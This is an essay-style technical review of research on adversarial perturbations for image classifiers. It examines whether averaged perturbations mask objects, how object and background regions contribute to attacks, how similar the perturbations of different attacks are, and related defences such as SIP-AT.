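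Menn and colleagues could reply that the noisy perturbation also contains fragments of the object, and that these fragments cause the wrong predictions. That is possible, but the 0.0% result can't establish it. The 2022 preprint called human-recognisable information "the key conspirator" behind the wrong predictions, while the 2023 version acknowledges that other factors may contribute.

It is also hard to say how much of the averaged perturbations' success on other networks comes from what people can see. A pattern that the 270 source models share should transfer well whether or not a person can recognise it. Recognisability is also not closely related to attack strength. VGG-16 recognised the averaged Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations equally often, but the DeepFool ones were stronger attacks on all four networks. The participants saw perturbations with the relative sizes of their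 values intact, while the attack test kept only the signs, which gives faint background values the same weight as a clear outline.

In 2022 Menn and colleagues tried to isolate the visible part of the perturbation by setting to zero every value smaller in magnitude than the perturbation's average. The remaining pattern still fooled the test models. ResNet-50, for example, labelled a wallet as a mailbag. This suggests that the larger values are enough to fool a model on at least some images, although the preprint gives only examples and no success rate. In 2023 the researchers took a more direct approach and separated the object region from the background.

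### Whether untrained networks would show the same outline

A score of 80.7% on the recognition tests shows that the object is visible in the perturbation, but not that the networks' training put it there, and testing more participants would not change that. A convolutional network can trace edges without having learned anything, as the toy network with a random filter showed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some sensitivity maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training. People could presumably recognize a teapot from its edges too.

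Plain gradients pass the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. At first sight this is reassuring for perturbations, which come from the same gradients. But Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map can pass simply because it is noisy. The test often measures the similarity of the maps before and after randomisation with an index called SSIM, which contains this factor:

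$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small, so the test counts them as different. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomising the network from the amount of noise in the map.

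This matters a lot for averaged perturbations, because averaging removes the noise that helps a single gradient pass the test. An edge pattern too faint to notice in each network's gradient could become visible in the average, so the good result for plain gradients may not carry over. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a version of the test that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise, and a similar test would suit averaged perturbations better.

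SmoothGrad, which also averages gradients, is the closest tested case, and the results are mixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts it as passing but notes that a randomised network's map becomes "a noisy edge detector" instead of complete noise. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested it on 40 images with a network that recognises crop diseases. After the researchers randomised the classifier and the last block of layers before it, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original. When they randomised the whole network, the correlation fell to 0.26. The paper concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists SmoothGrad as passing but cautions that results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset.

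Unlike these studies, Menn and colleagues average over many networks, which favours them because edges from untrained networks should largely cancel in such an average. The masking effect is also a claim about signs, so a test that ignores them is too strict. For example, Binder and colleagues note that a method called Integrated Gradients failed the original test, which ignored signs, but passed when other researchers compared the signed maps.

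The masking effect also appeared with two attacks that don't use gradients. Menn and colleagues ran the Square attack on 40 images and averaged about 27,000 perturbations for each. They ran the One-pixel attack, set to change three pixels at a time, on 10 images. Ten runs on each of 270 networks gave at most 8,100 pixel changes per image and took about 80 hours per image on one graphics processor. These results suggest that backpropagation itself doesn't produce the outline. But an untrained network could still be more sensitive at edges, and a search would find that sensitivity too.

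Another criticism of the randomisation tests is that their images may contain little besides the object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit, so a random network's map may highlight the digit just as a trained network's map should. The similarity of the two maps then reveals little about the method. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since its photographs tend to show one centred object. Masking experiments on the same photographs have the same limitation, because a perturbation may show a shark either because the network learned about sharks or because nothing else in the water has edges.

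Yona and Greenfeld avoided this problem by designing tasks with more than one object. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, its gradient maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and a network without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs.

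The same design would work for masking. Researchers could train many networks on such pairs, compute untargeted perturbations for each pair and average them. If masking reflects what the networks learned, the average should contain a negative of the espresso and little trace of the baboon. Edges that come from the architecture alone should appear in both halves.

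## Object and background: which part of the perturbation fools the classifier

If a perturbation fools a classifier by masking the object, most of the damage should come from the part of the perturbation on the object. In 2023 Menn and colleagues tested this by splitting each averaged perturbation along the outline of the labelled object and adding each part to the image separately.

### Cutting along the outline

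The outlines came from ImageNet-S, a dataset that labels the pixels belonging to objects in ImageNet photographs. Menn and colleagues found it hard to define a human-identifiable feature precisely, so they counted everything inside the outline as one, reasoning that people recognise objects mainly by that area. They replaced each value in each part of the perturbation with its sign times epsilon, as in their test of attack strength, and left the rest of the image unchanged. The table shows the four test models' average accuracy on the 200 images, with ranges covering the three gradient-based attacks.

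| Part of the perturbation added | With noisy copies, epsilon 0.02 | Without noisy copies, epsilon 0.02 | Without noisy copies, epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Object region only | 32.2–37.0% | 32.9–39.2% | as low as 11.3% |
| Background only | 60.6–69.0% | 65.0–69.8% | 61.4–66.9% |

In the first column, the object part of the perturbation lowers accuracy by 45 to 50 percentage points and the background part by 13 to 21. The ratio of object area to background area is 0.83, so the object covers about 45% of the image. Per unit of area, the object part is roughly 2.5 to 4.7 times as damaging. The two losses add up to between 58 and 71 points, close to the 62 to 69 points lost with the whole perturbation, so the two parts seem to act largely independently.

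This is good evidence about location, but weaker evidence about recognisable features. The region inside the outline also contains any speckle that survived the averaging and any pattern that networks respond to but people can't see. If the networks relied on an invisible texture on the shark's skin, the object part would still fool them more than the background part.

### What equal steps can and can't show

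The sign step shifts every pixel value it changes by exactly epsilon. The comparison can therefore show that object pixels matter more to the classifier, but not that the attack changes them more.

Even the first of these conclusions needs some care, because the perturbation came from other networks. For a linear score of the correct class, adding the part of the perturbation in region $R$ lowers the score by

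$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in R} a_i\,|w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the test model's weight for pixel value $i$, and $a_i$ is +1 if the perturbation moves that value in the direction that lowers the score and −1 otherwise. The damage depends on both the size of the weights and how often the source models gave the right direction. Suppose the object and the background have the same total weight, but the signs are right for 80% of the weight on the object and 60% of the weight on the background. Perturbing the object then lowers the score by 0.6 of the possible maximum, and perturbing the background lowers it by 0.2, even though the test model is equally sensitive to both regions.

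This seems plausible for photographs, since sharks look broadly alike while networks may pick up different cues from the surroundings. Cutting up a single network's perturbation and testing the pieces on that same network would largely remove the problem, because nearly all the signs should then be right. Menn and colleagues cut up only averaged perturbations, so we can't tell from their result whether a single-network perturbation also fools the classifier mainly through the part covering the object.

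Where an attack puts its changes depends partly on how it measures their size. BIM pushes most pixel values towards the same limit, so it has little room to concentrate its changes on the object. An attack that penalises total size has more freedom to concentrate them. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares two such attacks on CIFAR-10 by dividing the total perturbation in the foreground by the total in the background. One attack penalises Euclidean length and the other uses LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal responses that is meant to track human judgements of similarity. The LPIPS attack put relatively more of its change in the background, so there is probably no general rule for where adversarial perturbations concentrate.

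### Random noise on the object as a missing control

At an epsilon of 0.02, the size of the change alone can't explain the effect of the object part, because random steps of that size over the whole image left accuracy at 82.0%. Menn and colleagues report this control only for the whole image and only at 0.02, but they raised epsilon in steps of 0.01 up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255. Random noise that strong could substantially lower accuracy by itself.

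People also often notice changes of this size. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. The participants did poorly at an epsilon of 1/255, but their success rate passed 80% at 8/255, or about 0.03.

The closest substitute for the missing control comes from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They used about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, sorted into 10 broad classes, and added Gaussian noise either to the object or to the background. Their weakest noise had a standard deviation of 30/255, or about 0.12, slightly more than random steps of 0.1 would have. To compare networks that differ in their general tolerance of noise, they defined relative foreground sensitivity:

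$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

$a_{bg}$ and $a_{fg}$ are the accuracies with noise in the background and on the object, and $\bar a$ is their mean. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, which is 0.2 for a mean of 0.9. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object does more harm. For comparison, the object and background parts of the averaged perturbations at an epsilon of 0.02 would give a value between 0.24 and 0.37, which means the object part does clearly more harm, though the value is far below the maximum.

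Moayeri and colleagues found that networks are on average more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, and the result was similar when the noise in both regions had the same Euclidean length. So some of the gap at an epsilon of 0.1 would probably also appear with random noise. The fall to 11.3% may come from both the adversarial pattern and ordinary damage to the object, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

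A perturbation that stops abruptly at the object's outline leaves a faint silhouette, whatever pattern it contains. Random signs confined to the object would also test whether this silhouette affects the classifier. Position could be another confound, since objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph and pixels near the border fall within fewer of a network's filter windows. Cutting each perturbation along the outline of an object in a different photograph would help test for this.

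The effect of the background perturbation levels off as epsilon grows. In a linear model, five times the epsilon would lower the score by five times as much, yet accuracy falls by only about three to four points between an epsilon of 0.02 and 0.1. The intact object may be enough for the classifier to keep its label in most photographs. But the researchers computed the pattern for small changes to the whole image, then scaled it up without recomputing the gradient. A background pattern designed for a large epsilon, with the object left unchanged, could be much more effective.

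### Halos around the object

The cut between object and background passes through the unexplained halos mentioned earlier. Menn and colleagues saw these halos in many averaged perturbations, including around the shark and the tree frog, and also on CIFAR-10.

One possible explanation is that the network uses filters that respond to edges. Suppose it recognises a pale shark partly by the jump in brightness between the skin and the dark water. The shark score then rises with the brightness of the last pixels inside the outline and falls with the brightness of the first pixels outside it. An attack that lowers this score darkens the skin and brightens the water next to it, which leaves a band of the opposite sign just outside the shark. The band's width would depend on how far the filters reach. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the edge responses may have little to do with what the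 network has learned about sharks.

The outer part of the halos counts as background, so some of the 13-to-21-point drop caused by the background part of the perturbation may come from a narrow strip along the outline, where the perturbation still affects the object's shape. Widening the outline by a few pixels and repeating the test would show how much.

### How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

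Independent evidence suggests that the background matters. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

A network may be able to use the background without needing it. To measure how much networks need it, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy should reflect the background's information about the class. The difference was 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 82.3% with same-class backgrounds to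 76.3% with random-class backgrounds.

That drop in accuracy is smaller than the one caused by the background part of an averaged perturbation, even though the perturbation changes no pixel by more than 2%. The comparison is loose, because telling nine broad classes apart is easier than choosing among 1,000. Still, it suggests that the background perturbation may make the surroundings misleading as well as less helpful to the classifier.

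A misleading background can override the object in an image. Xiao and colleagues searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of other objects as insects. These experiments replaced the whole background, so they show how much a background can affect the prediction when it can change freely, not how much a small perturbation can.

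The researchers also estimate that a network trained on the original nine-class images relies on the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. They counted an image if the network classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the object appeared on a random background. This could overstate the reliance somewhat, because the random background may itself have caused some of the errors. Any replacement background has this problem to some degree. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, uses black, white and random-noise backgrounds as alternative controls.

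Reliance on backgrounds also varies a lot by class. Moayeri and colleagues found that ships and birds often had low foreground sensitivity, with many images where noise on the background did more harm than noise on the object. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. The 20 classes in the perturbation experiment include the great white shark, which people usually photograph in water, and the teapot, which has no such typical setting. An average over all 20 classes could hide a large difference between these two.

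Networks can also learn to rely less on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on random-background test images rose by 17.3 points, and it did little better than guessing when shown only backgrounds. The perturbations could be tested on such a network. If the background part exploits learned associations between scenes and classes, it should be much weaker there. If it works equally well, the halos or some more general sensitivity would better explain its effect.

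### Attacks that change only one region

Menn and colleagues computed each perturbation for the whole image and masked it afterwards. Other researchers confine the attack to a region from the start, so they can optimize the perturbation for that region.

The closest comparison of the two regions comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*. They used attacks that change only one, three or five pixels, and restricted the search to either the foreground or the background. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing a single pixel in either region could change the label, but the foreground was far more vulnerable. This supports the claim that object pixels matter more. It also avoids two weaknesses of the cutting experiment, because the attack optimises for the region it may change and works directly on the network under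 test. But an attack on a handful of pixels depends on finding a few very sensitive points, so it reveals less about the combined effect of thousands of small changes.

Attacks that can change many pixels can also succeed by changing only the background. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, Li and Chen (2020) built an untargeted attack that uses only the network's loss, not its gradients. When the attack could change the whole image, it fooled Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 every time. They report that it still works when restricted to pixels outside the object.

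*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a similar result with a gradient-based attack on Inception v3. The altered photographs looked almost identical to the originals, but the attack was tested on only a limited number of examples.

These attacks are consistent with the finding that the background part of an averaged perturbation leaves accuracy above 60%. Li and Chen's attack searches for the weakness of one network, using only the background. The averaged perturbation contains what 270 networks have in common, and its background part was meant to work together with the object part. Background perturbations can therefore fool a single network, even if the weaknesses that many networks share are mainly on the object.

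If visible changes are allowed, the altered region can be very small. *LaVAN* (2018) reports noise patches that cover no more than 2% of the image and none of the main object, yet fool Inception v3 with very high success rates. The same patch can work on different images and in different positions. In the network's gradients, the patch often appeared to contribute little or nothing to the wrong answer, so gradient maps may not reliably show what fooled a network.

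Cruder changes to the background are less effective at fooling the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that about 60% of Inception v3's classifications were unchanged by simple alterations to the pixels outside the object, and concludes that a strong attack needs to change the object. But in a test on Baidu's online classifier, altering random regions worked better than altering the object, which surprised the researchers. The object tends to be important, but there are exceptions for some classifiers as well as some classes.

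Researchers also have practical reasons for choosing which region to perturb. *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* (2022) confines the attack to a detected object to change fewer pixels. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that attacks should treat the object and the background differently, because viewers pay more attention to the object and are more likely to find changes there suspicious.

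### Adversarial training that spares the object

The distinction between object and background has also led to new defences, the simplest of which is to remove the background. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that training on foreground pixels alone helped with both natural and attacked images on two datasets. Removing the background leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change, but the method needs an outline of the object for every image.

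Redgrave and Czajka keep the whole image and modify adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples that it recomputes as it learns. Standard adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images. A common explanation is that the network stops using patterns that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. Redgrave and Czajka reasoned that many of these patterns are worth keeping if they lie on the object, so their method, SIP-AT, leaves the important pixels untouched during training:

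$$\delta' = \delta\cdot(1-M)$$

$M$ is a map with the value 1 at important pixels and 0 elsewhere. For CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the maps came from outlines of the bird drawn by people. Other maps came from the gradient of an adversarially trained network and kept the smallest set of pixel values that made up half of the gradient's total magnitude. These gradient maps sometimes included surroundings such as a hummingbird feeder.

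The table shows some of the results. In the tests, the attacks could change any pixel. PART, a rival method, does nearly the opposite. It allows smaller perturbations outside the important regions, so that training concentrates on the object.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
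| | Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 4.6% |
| | PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 4.2% |
| | SIP-AT, human outlines | 52.3% | 42.7% | 5.0% |
| | SIP-AT, computed maps | 57.2% | 44.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 28.4% |
| | PART | 80.0% | 75.3% | 34.9% |
| | SIP-AT, computed maps | 82.3% | 77.7% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 45.5% |
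| | PART | 78.5% | 73.9% | 33.8% |
| | SIP-AT, computed maps | 86.1% | 81.3% | 36.5% |

SIP-AT with computed maps had the highest clean accuracy of all the adversarial training methods in the study. Its advantage is less consistent with human outlines. Friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples, did slightly better on clean bird photographs (53.2% on ResNet-50). Against strong attacks, SIP-AT is sometimes much less accurate than standard adversarial training. At 8/255, it is 9 points lower on WideResNet-34 and also falls behind on both CIFAR-100 networks.

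When human outlines were used to keep perturbations off the bird during training, a ResNet-50 kept 65% of its clean accuracy at an epsilon of 2/255 under attacks that could change the bird. The one with standard adversarial training kept 64%. This is rather surprising, because the cutting experiment suggests that attacks do most of their damage on the object, which should leave a network trained without perturbed birds nearly defenceless. A likely reason for the result is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that become less sensitive to small changes in the background also become less sensitive on the bird. The success of SIP-AT therefore doesn't imply that attacks do their damage in the background.

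It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from sparing the object in particular. PART concentrates its perturbations on the important regions and also improves on standard adversarial training for two of the three networks in the table. Both methods weaken the training attack, which could raise clean accuracy regardless of which pixels are spared. A version that spares an equal number of randomly chosen pixels would separate the two explanations, but Redgrave and Czajka did not include one in their comparison.

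## How similar the perturbations of different attacks are

If every untargeted attack lowers the contrast of the same features in a photograph, different attacks should produce similar perturbations. Menn and colleagues made this prediction in 2023 and tested it on the three gradient-based attacks. They reasoned that the key features of a photograph don't depend on the attack, while the noise differs almost entirely from one perturbation to another. Averaging perturbations over networks removes noise, so it should make those of different attacks more alike.

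### Cosine similarity

Their measure is cosine similarity. For two perturbations $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The denominator is the product of the two Euclidean lengths, so the measure compares the perturbations' patterns regardless of their size. A perturbation and a fainter copy of it score 1, and a perturbation and its negative score −1.

Unrelated perturbations have a cosine similarity close to 0 when they have many values. Suppose two perturbations $u$ and $v$ change each of $d$ pixel values by +0.02 or −0.02 at random. Each product $u_i v_i$ is then +0.0004 or −0.0004. These products mostly cancel, so their sum typically has a magnitude of about $0.0004\sqrt{d}$, while the product of the two lengths is $0.0004d$. Dividing the first by the second gives a typical cosine magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The object region of an ImageNet photograph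 contains roughly 68,000 values, so the typical magnitude there is about 0.004.

Smooth patterns can have higher cosine similarity by chance. If blocks of 10 by 10 pixels changed together in all three colours, the same region would contain only about 230 independent values, and the typical chance cosine would be about 0.07.

Menn and colleagues calculated the cosines on the object region only and averaged them over the 200 ImageNet images. Cosines between the perturbations of different attacks were 0.13 to 0.31 when the perturbations came from a single model. When the perturbations were averaged over 270 networks, the cosines were 0.40 to 0.58 without noisy copies and 0.43 to 0.64 with them. Chance can't explain any of these values. The single-model values are above zero partly because all three attacks used the gradients of the same network, ResNet-50.

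### Missing comparisons

The preprint does not report a baseline for different images, such as the cosine between a BIM perturbation for a photograph of a shark and a DeepFool perturbation for one of a lemon. A value near zero would mean that the similarity between attacks comes from the particular photograph, while a value of 0.3 would mean that much of the similarity does not depend on the photograph.

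A high baseline is quite possible, because a single perturbation can fool a network on many different images. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) studies these universal perturbations and scores them by the share of images whose label they change. If networks have weaknesses that don't depend on the image, the averaged perturbations for a shark and a lemon could both exploit them.

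A colour cast could also raise the cosines. Menn and colleagues correct the cast when they display a perturbation, but they do not say whether they removed it before calculating the cosines. Two otherwise unrelated perturbations would have a cosine of 0.2 if they shared a uniform shift half as large as their standard deviation.

The researchers could easily check both problems with the perturbations they already have. They could subtract the mean of each colour, then compare perturbations for different photographs within the same outline. The cosine for the background would also be useful, because if masking occurs, attacks should agree more on the object than around it. The perturbations of two attacks can be similar without either looking like a negative of the object, so the cosines support masking only in combination with the recognition tests.

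### Attacks that use no gradients

BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool all follow gradients, which could explain some of their similarity. But the Square and One-pixel attacks, which search for changes using only the network's scores, also produced the masking effect, so the outline can't be an artefact of backpropagation.

The Square attack tries squares that gradually shrink. Menn and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and set the initial square size to 10% of the image, which is about 71 pixels across in a 224 by 224 image. A single run can therefore produce only a blocky pattern. The 100 runs on each network took about five hours per image on one graphics card, which limited the test to 40 images, two from each class.

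The One-pixel attack changes only a few pixels but can change them a lot. It starts with random candidates, each a list of positions and colours, and repeatedly combines them and keeps the more damaging ones. Menn and colleagues used 200 candidates and 400 rounds, and the amount of computation limited them to 10 images.

Neither attack needed noisy copies, because both are already random. The Square result also shows that the outline doesn't depend on extremely small changes. A gradient describes a network's response to an infinitesimal change, whereas the Square attack tests changes of a definite size.

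The One-pixel result is weaker evidence, because the usual version of that attack replaces a pixel's colour outright. A pixel value of 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall by 0.9. If the new colours were random, the average change at a pixel with value $x$ would be $0.5 - x$, so the average perturbation would be a negative of the photograph even if the network had no influence on the result. The researchers do not say in the preprint whether they corrected for this. The Square attack largely avoids the problem, since it changes every value by the same small amount.

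The 2023 preprint supports masking in these two attacks with example pictures. Its cosines cover all 200 images, so they apparently include only the gradient-based attacks. A cosine between the Square and BIM perturbations for the same 40 images would test the prediction better than any of the reported values.

### Two explanations for values near 0.5

Menn and colleagues describe the rise in similarity as convergence, but even the averaged perturbations differ considerably, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Either the attacks produce different patterns, or the averages still contain a lot of noise. The following calculation, which is not from either preprint, shows that the published values fit both explanations.

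Split each perturbation into four unrelated parts and let each letter stand for a share of the squared length:

- $s$ is the part that all attacks and networks share.
- $k$ is peculiar to the network but the same for every attack on it.
- $a$ is peculiar to the attack but the same on every network.
- $e$ is everything else, including noise.

The shares add up to 1. Averaging over $m$ networks leaves $s$ and $a$ unchanged and divides $k$ and $e$ by $m$. The cosine between two attacks on the same networks is then

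$$\cos(m) = \frac{s + k/m}{s + a + (k+e)/m}$$

For a single network this reduces to $s + k$. If we use round values of 0.2 for single-model perturbations and 0.5 for the average of 270 networks without noisy copies, $s$ must be about 0.0022 larger than $a$, but the size of either is barely constrained.

At one extreme, $a$ is zero, and the part shared by all attacks and networks is 0.22% of a single perturbation's squared length. This part becomes noticeable only because averaging shrinks the rest. But $s$ and $a$ could also both be about 10%, and then the attacks would differ in ways that averaging can't remove. The table lists the predicted cosine for each split.

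| Networks averaged | Shared part 10%, attack part 10% | Shared part 0.22%, no attack part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 270 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 |

For averages of up to 270 networks, the explanations' predictions differ most at around 30 networks. Plotting similarity against the number of networks would therefore help to tell the explanations apart. This would only require averaging over subsets of the 270 networks, without running new attacks.

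The noisy copies raised the range of cosines from 0.40–0.58 to 0.43–0.64. If the shared part were 10%, averaging over networks would leave so little noise that ten noisy copies could raise the cosine by less than 0.01. This suggests that the true shared part is smaller, unless adding noise to the image also makes the attacks behave more alike.

Lasting differences between attacks are plausible. BIM changes most pixel values by a similar amount on every network, so nearly all networks influence the average perturbation equally. DeepFool gives more influence to networks that are harder to fool, because it produces longer perturbations on them. The attacks also stop at different points. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that alters the label, while BIM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured the cosine similarity between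 networks' internal activations before and after an attack. In the final layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it fell to nearly 0.2 for BIM, while Carlini-Wagner typically disturbed the activations less.

*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) provides some evidence that gradient-based attacks produce similar perturbations. It sorted the perturbations of seven such attacks on face images into seven groups by similarity. Every group contained perturbations from more than one attack, whereas attacks with distinctive patterns would each have formed their own group. The perturbations of BIM and RFGSM, which both use the sign of the gradient, were spread over the groups in almost the same proportions. This is a fairly easy test of similarity, though, because closely related attacks should produce similar noise as well as similar features.

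Two attacks can also both succeed when their perturbations have no similarity to each other. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM. One version used only low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the image, and another used only high frequencies, which are changes over a few pixels. Patterns from separate frequency bands have a cosine of exactly zero, but the two versions had similar success rates of 79% and 82% at an epsilon of 8/255 on 400 samples.

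### Similarity between networks

Knowing the cosine between perturbations from the same attack on different networks would settle most of this, but that number is missing. In the calculation above, this cosine equals $s + a$, which is 0.20 if both parts are 10% and about 0.002 if there is no attack part.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of different networks are almost orthogonal, with cosines close to 0. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), an ordinary gradient attack gave an average cosine of 0.185 among the networks used to compute it (the source networks), but only 0.024 between those networks and the test networks. An attack designed to find a weakness common to all the source networks raised these values slightly, to 0.193 and 0.032.

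A cosine of 0.024 is about nine times the typical chance value for a full ImageNet image. A small step changes a network's score in proportion to the cosine between the step and the gradient, so a perturbation with a cosine of this size does far more damage than random noise of the same length. In a small study of defences, *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine between gradients predicted transfer almost perfectly.

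If $s + a$ were 0.024, the shared part would be about 1.3% and the attack part about 1.1%. The similarity between attacks would then level off at about 0.55, however many networks the researchers added. Noisy copies could raise that similarity by up to 0.05, which is in line with the reported rise. So the shared part is probably small, and the differences between attacks probably remain as networks are added. This is only a guess, because the outside values come from gradients rather than finished perturbations and from other sets of networks. For networks of a single design, the measurements by Woerl and colleagues imply a much larger shared part of the gradient, about 16% to 26%.

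Using noisy copies of an image may make perturbations from different networks more similar, as well as reduce noise. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) combined gradient directions from several points near the image. The perturbations this produced from four networks were generally more similar to one another than those from the other attacks tested.

Menn and colleagues attribute transfer to an overlap in the features that perturbations alter. *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021) seems to contradict this. It tested adversarial images computed on one VGG network on three others that differed only in their starting weights. The images fooled all three but activated different internal representations, and the paper concludes that shared feature activation is not the cause of transfer. The two accounts may be compatible, since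 several networks could all depend on a shark's fin and still react differently when its contrast drops.

The same paper compared attacks within one VGG network and found that targeted attacks were less similar to each other than untargeted ones were. It attributes this to targeted attacks adding new representations of the target class. The cosines from Menn and colleagues cover only untargeted attacks, so they may not hold for targeted ones.

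### Resemblance that an attack imposes

Unlike the three gradient-based attacks, some attacks are designed to make the perturbation resemble the image. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes one called Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025.

IFAP first computes a perturbation from a network's gradients. It then breaks the perturbation down into frequencies and reshapes it to follow the image's frequency profile. A photograph of smooth skin therefore gets smoother noise than one of coarse fabric. Yoshida and Okuda also introduced Frequency Cosine Similarity, a score for how closely the noise's profile matches the image's. According to Doshisha University, IFAP fooled a wide range of networks, looked more natural than existing methods, and survived JPEG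 compression and blurring better.

We can infer little about masking from a high score on this measure, because a frequency profile records how much of each frequency is present but not where the light and dark areas are. For example, if the row of values 1, 1, −1, −1 repeats across an image, shifting the pattern by one pixel gives 1, −1, −1, 1. The two patterns have the same frequency profile, but the cosine between their pixel values is zero. Similarly, noise could have exactly the same frequency profile as a photograph of a shark without containing the shark's outline.

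Perturbations also develop frequency profiles without such a constraint, and these often differ from the image's own. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that perturbations tend to fall in the high frequencies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Filtering out the middle and high frequencies abruptly changed CLIP's internal features for adversarial images, but the features stayed stable for clean and randomly noisy ones. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the profile depends on both the dataset and the network. By contrast, *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) produces its perturbations through the decoder of an image-generating network, which concentrates them in the low frequencies.

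Replacing the network's gradient with random numbers, while leaving the rest of the attack unchanged, can show whether the attack procedure or the gradient produces a resemblance. IFAP's output should still match the image's frequency profile, because its constraint enforces the match. BIM without clipping should produce only random speckle, and averaging more of these perturbations should not reveal an object.

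## The generation effect: adding features of the target class

An untargeted attack can succeed just by making the object harder to recognise, but a targeted attack has to make the network predict one particular wrong class. A targeted perturbation should therefore contain something that networks associate with that class, even if it also masks the original object. Menn and colleagues looked for this generation effect by averaging perturbations over many networks, as they did for masking, but they report much less evidence for it.

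### A cat into a tiger and a hen into a cock

In 2022 Menn and colleagues attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with tiger as the target class. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack with both constants, $c$ and $\kappa$, set to 5. With $\kappa = 5$, the attack keeps pushing until the tiger logit leads every other logit by 5, which makes tiger about 150 times as probable as the next class. (That preprint limits these settings to targeted attacks, which may explain why the two preprints disagree about the untargeted ones.)

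The averaged perturbation turned the cat's fur orange, strengthened its stripes and changed its eyes from blue to orange. These changes were less pronounced with the perturbation from ResNet-50 alone. Menn and colleagues report similar results with BIM but show no pictures of them.

The 2023 preprint adds an example in which the image shows a hen and the target class is "cock". In the averaged version, the crest became larger and redder, the feathers became brighter, and a green patch appeared below the head. Menn and colleagues regard all of these as typical features of a cock.

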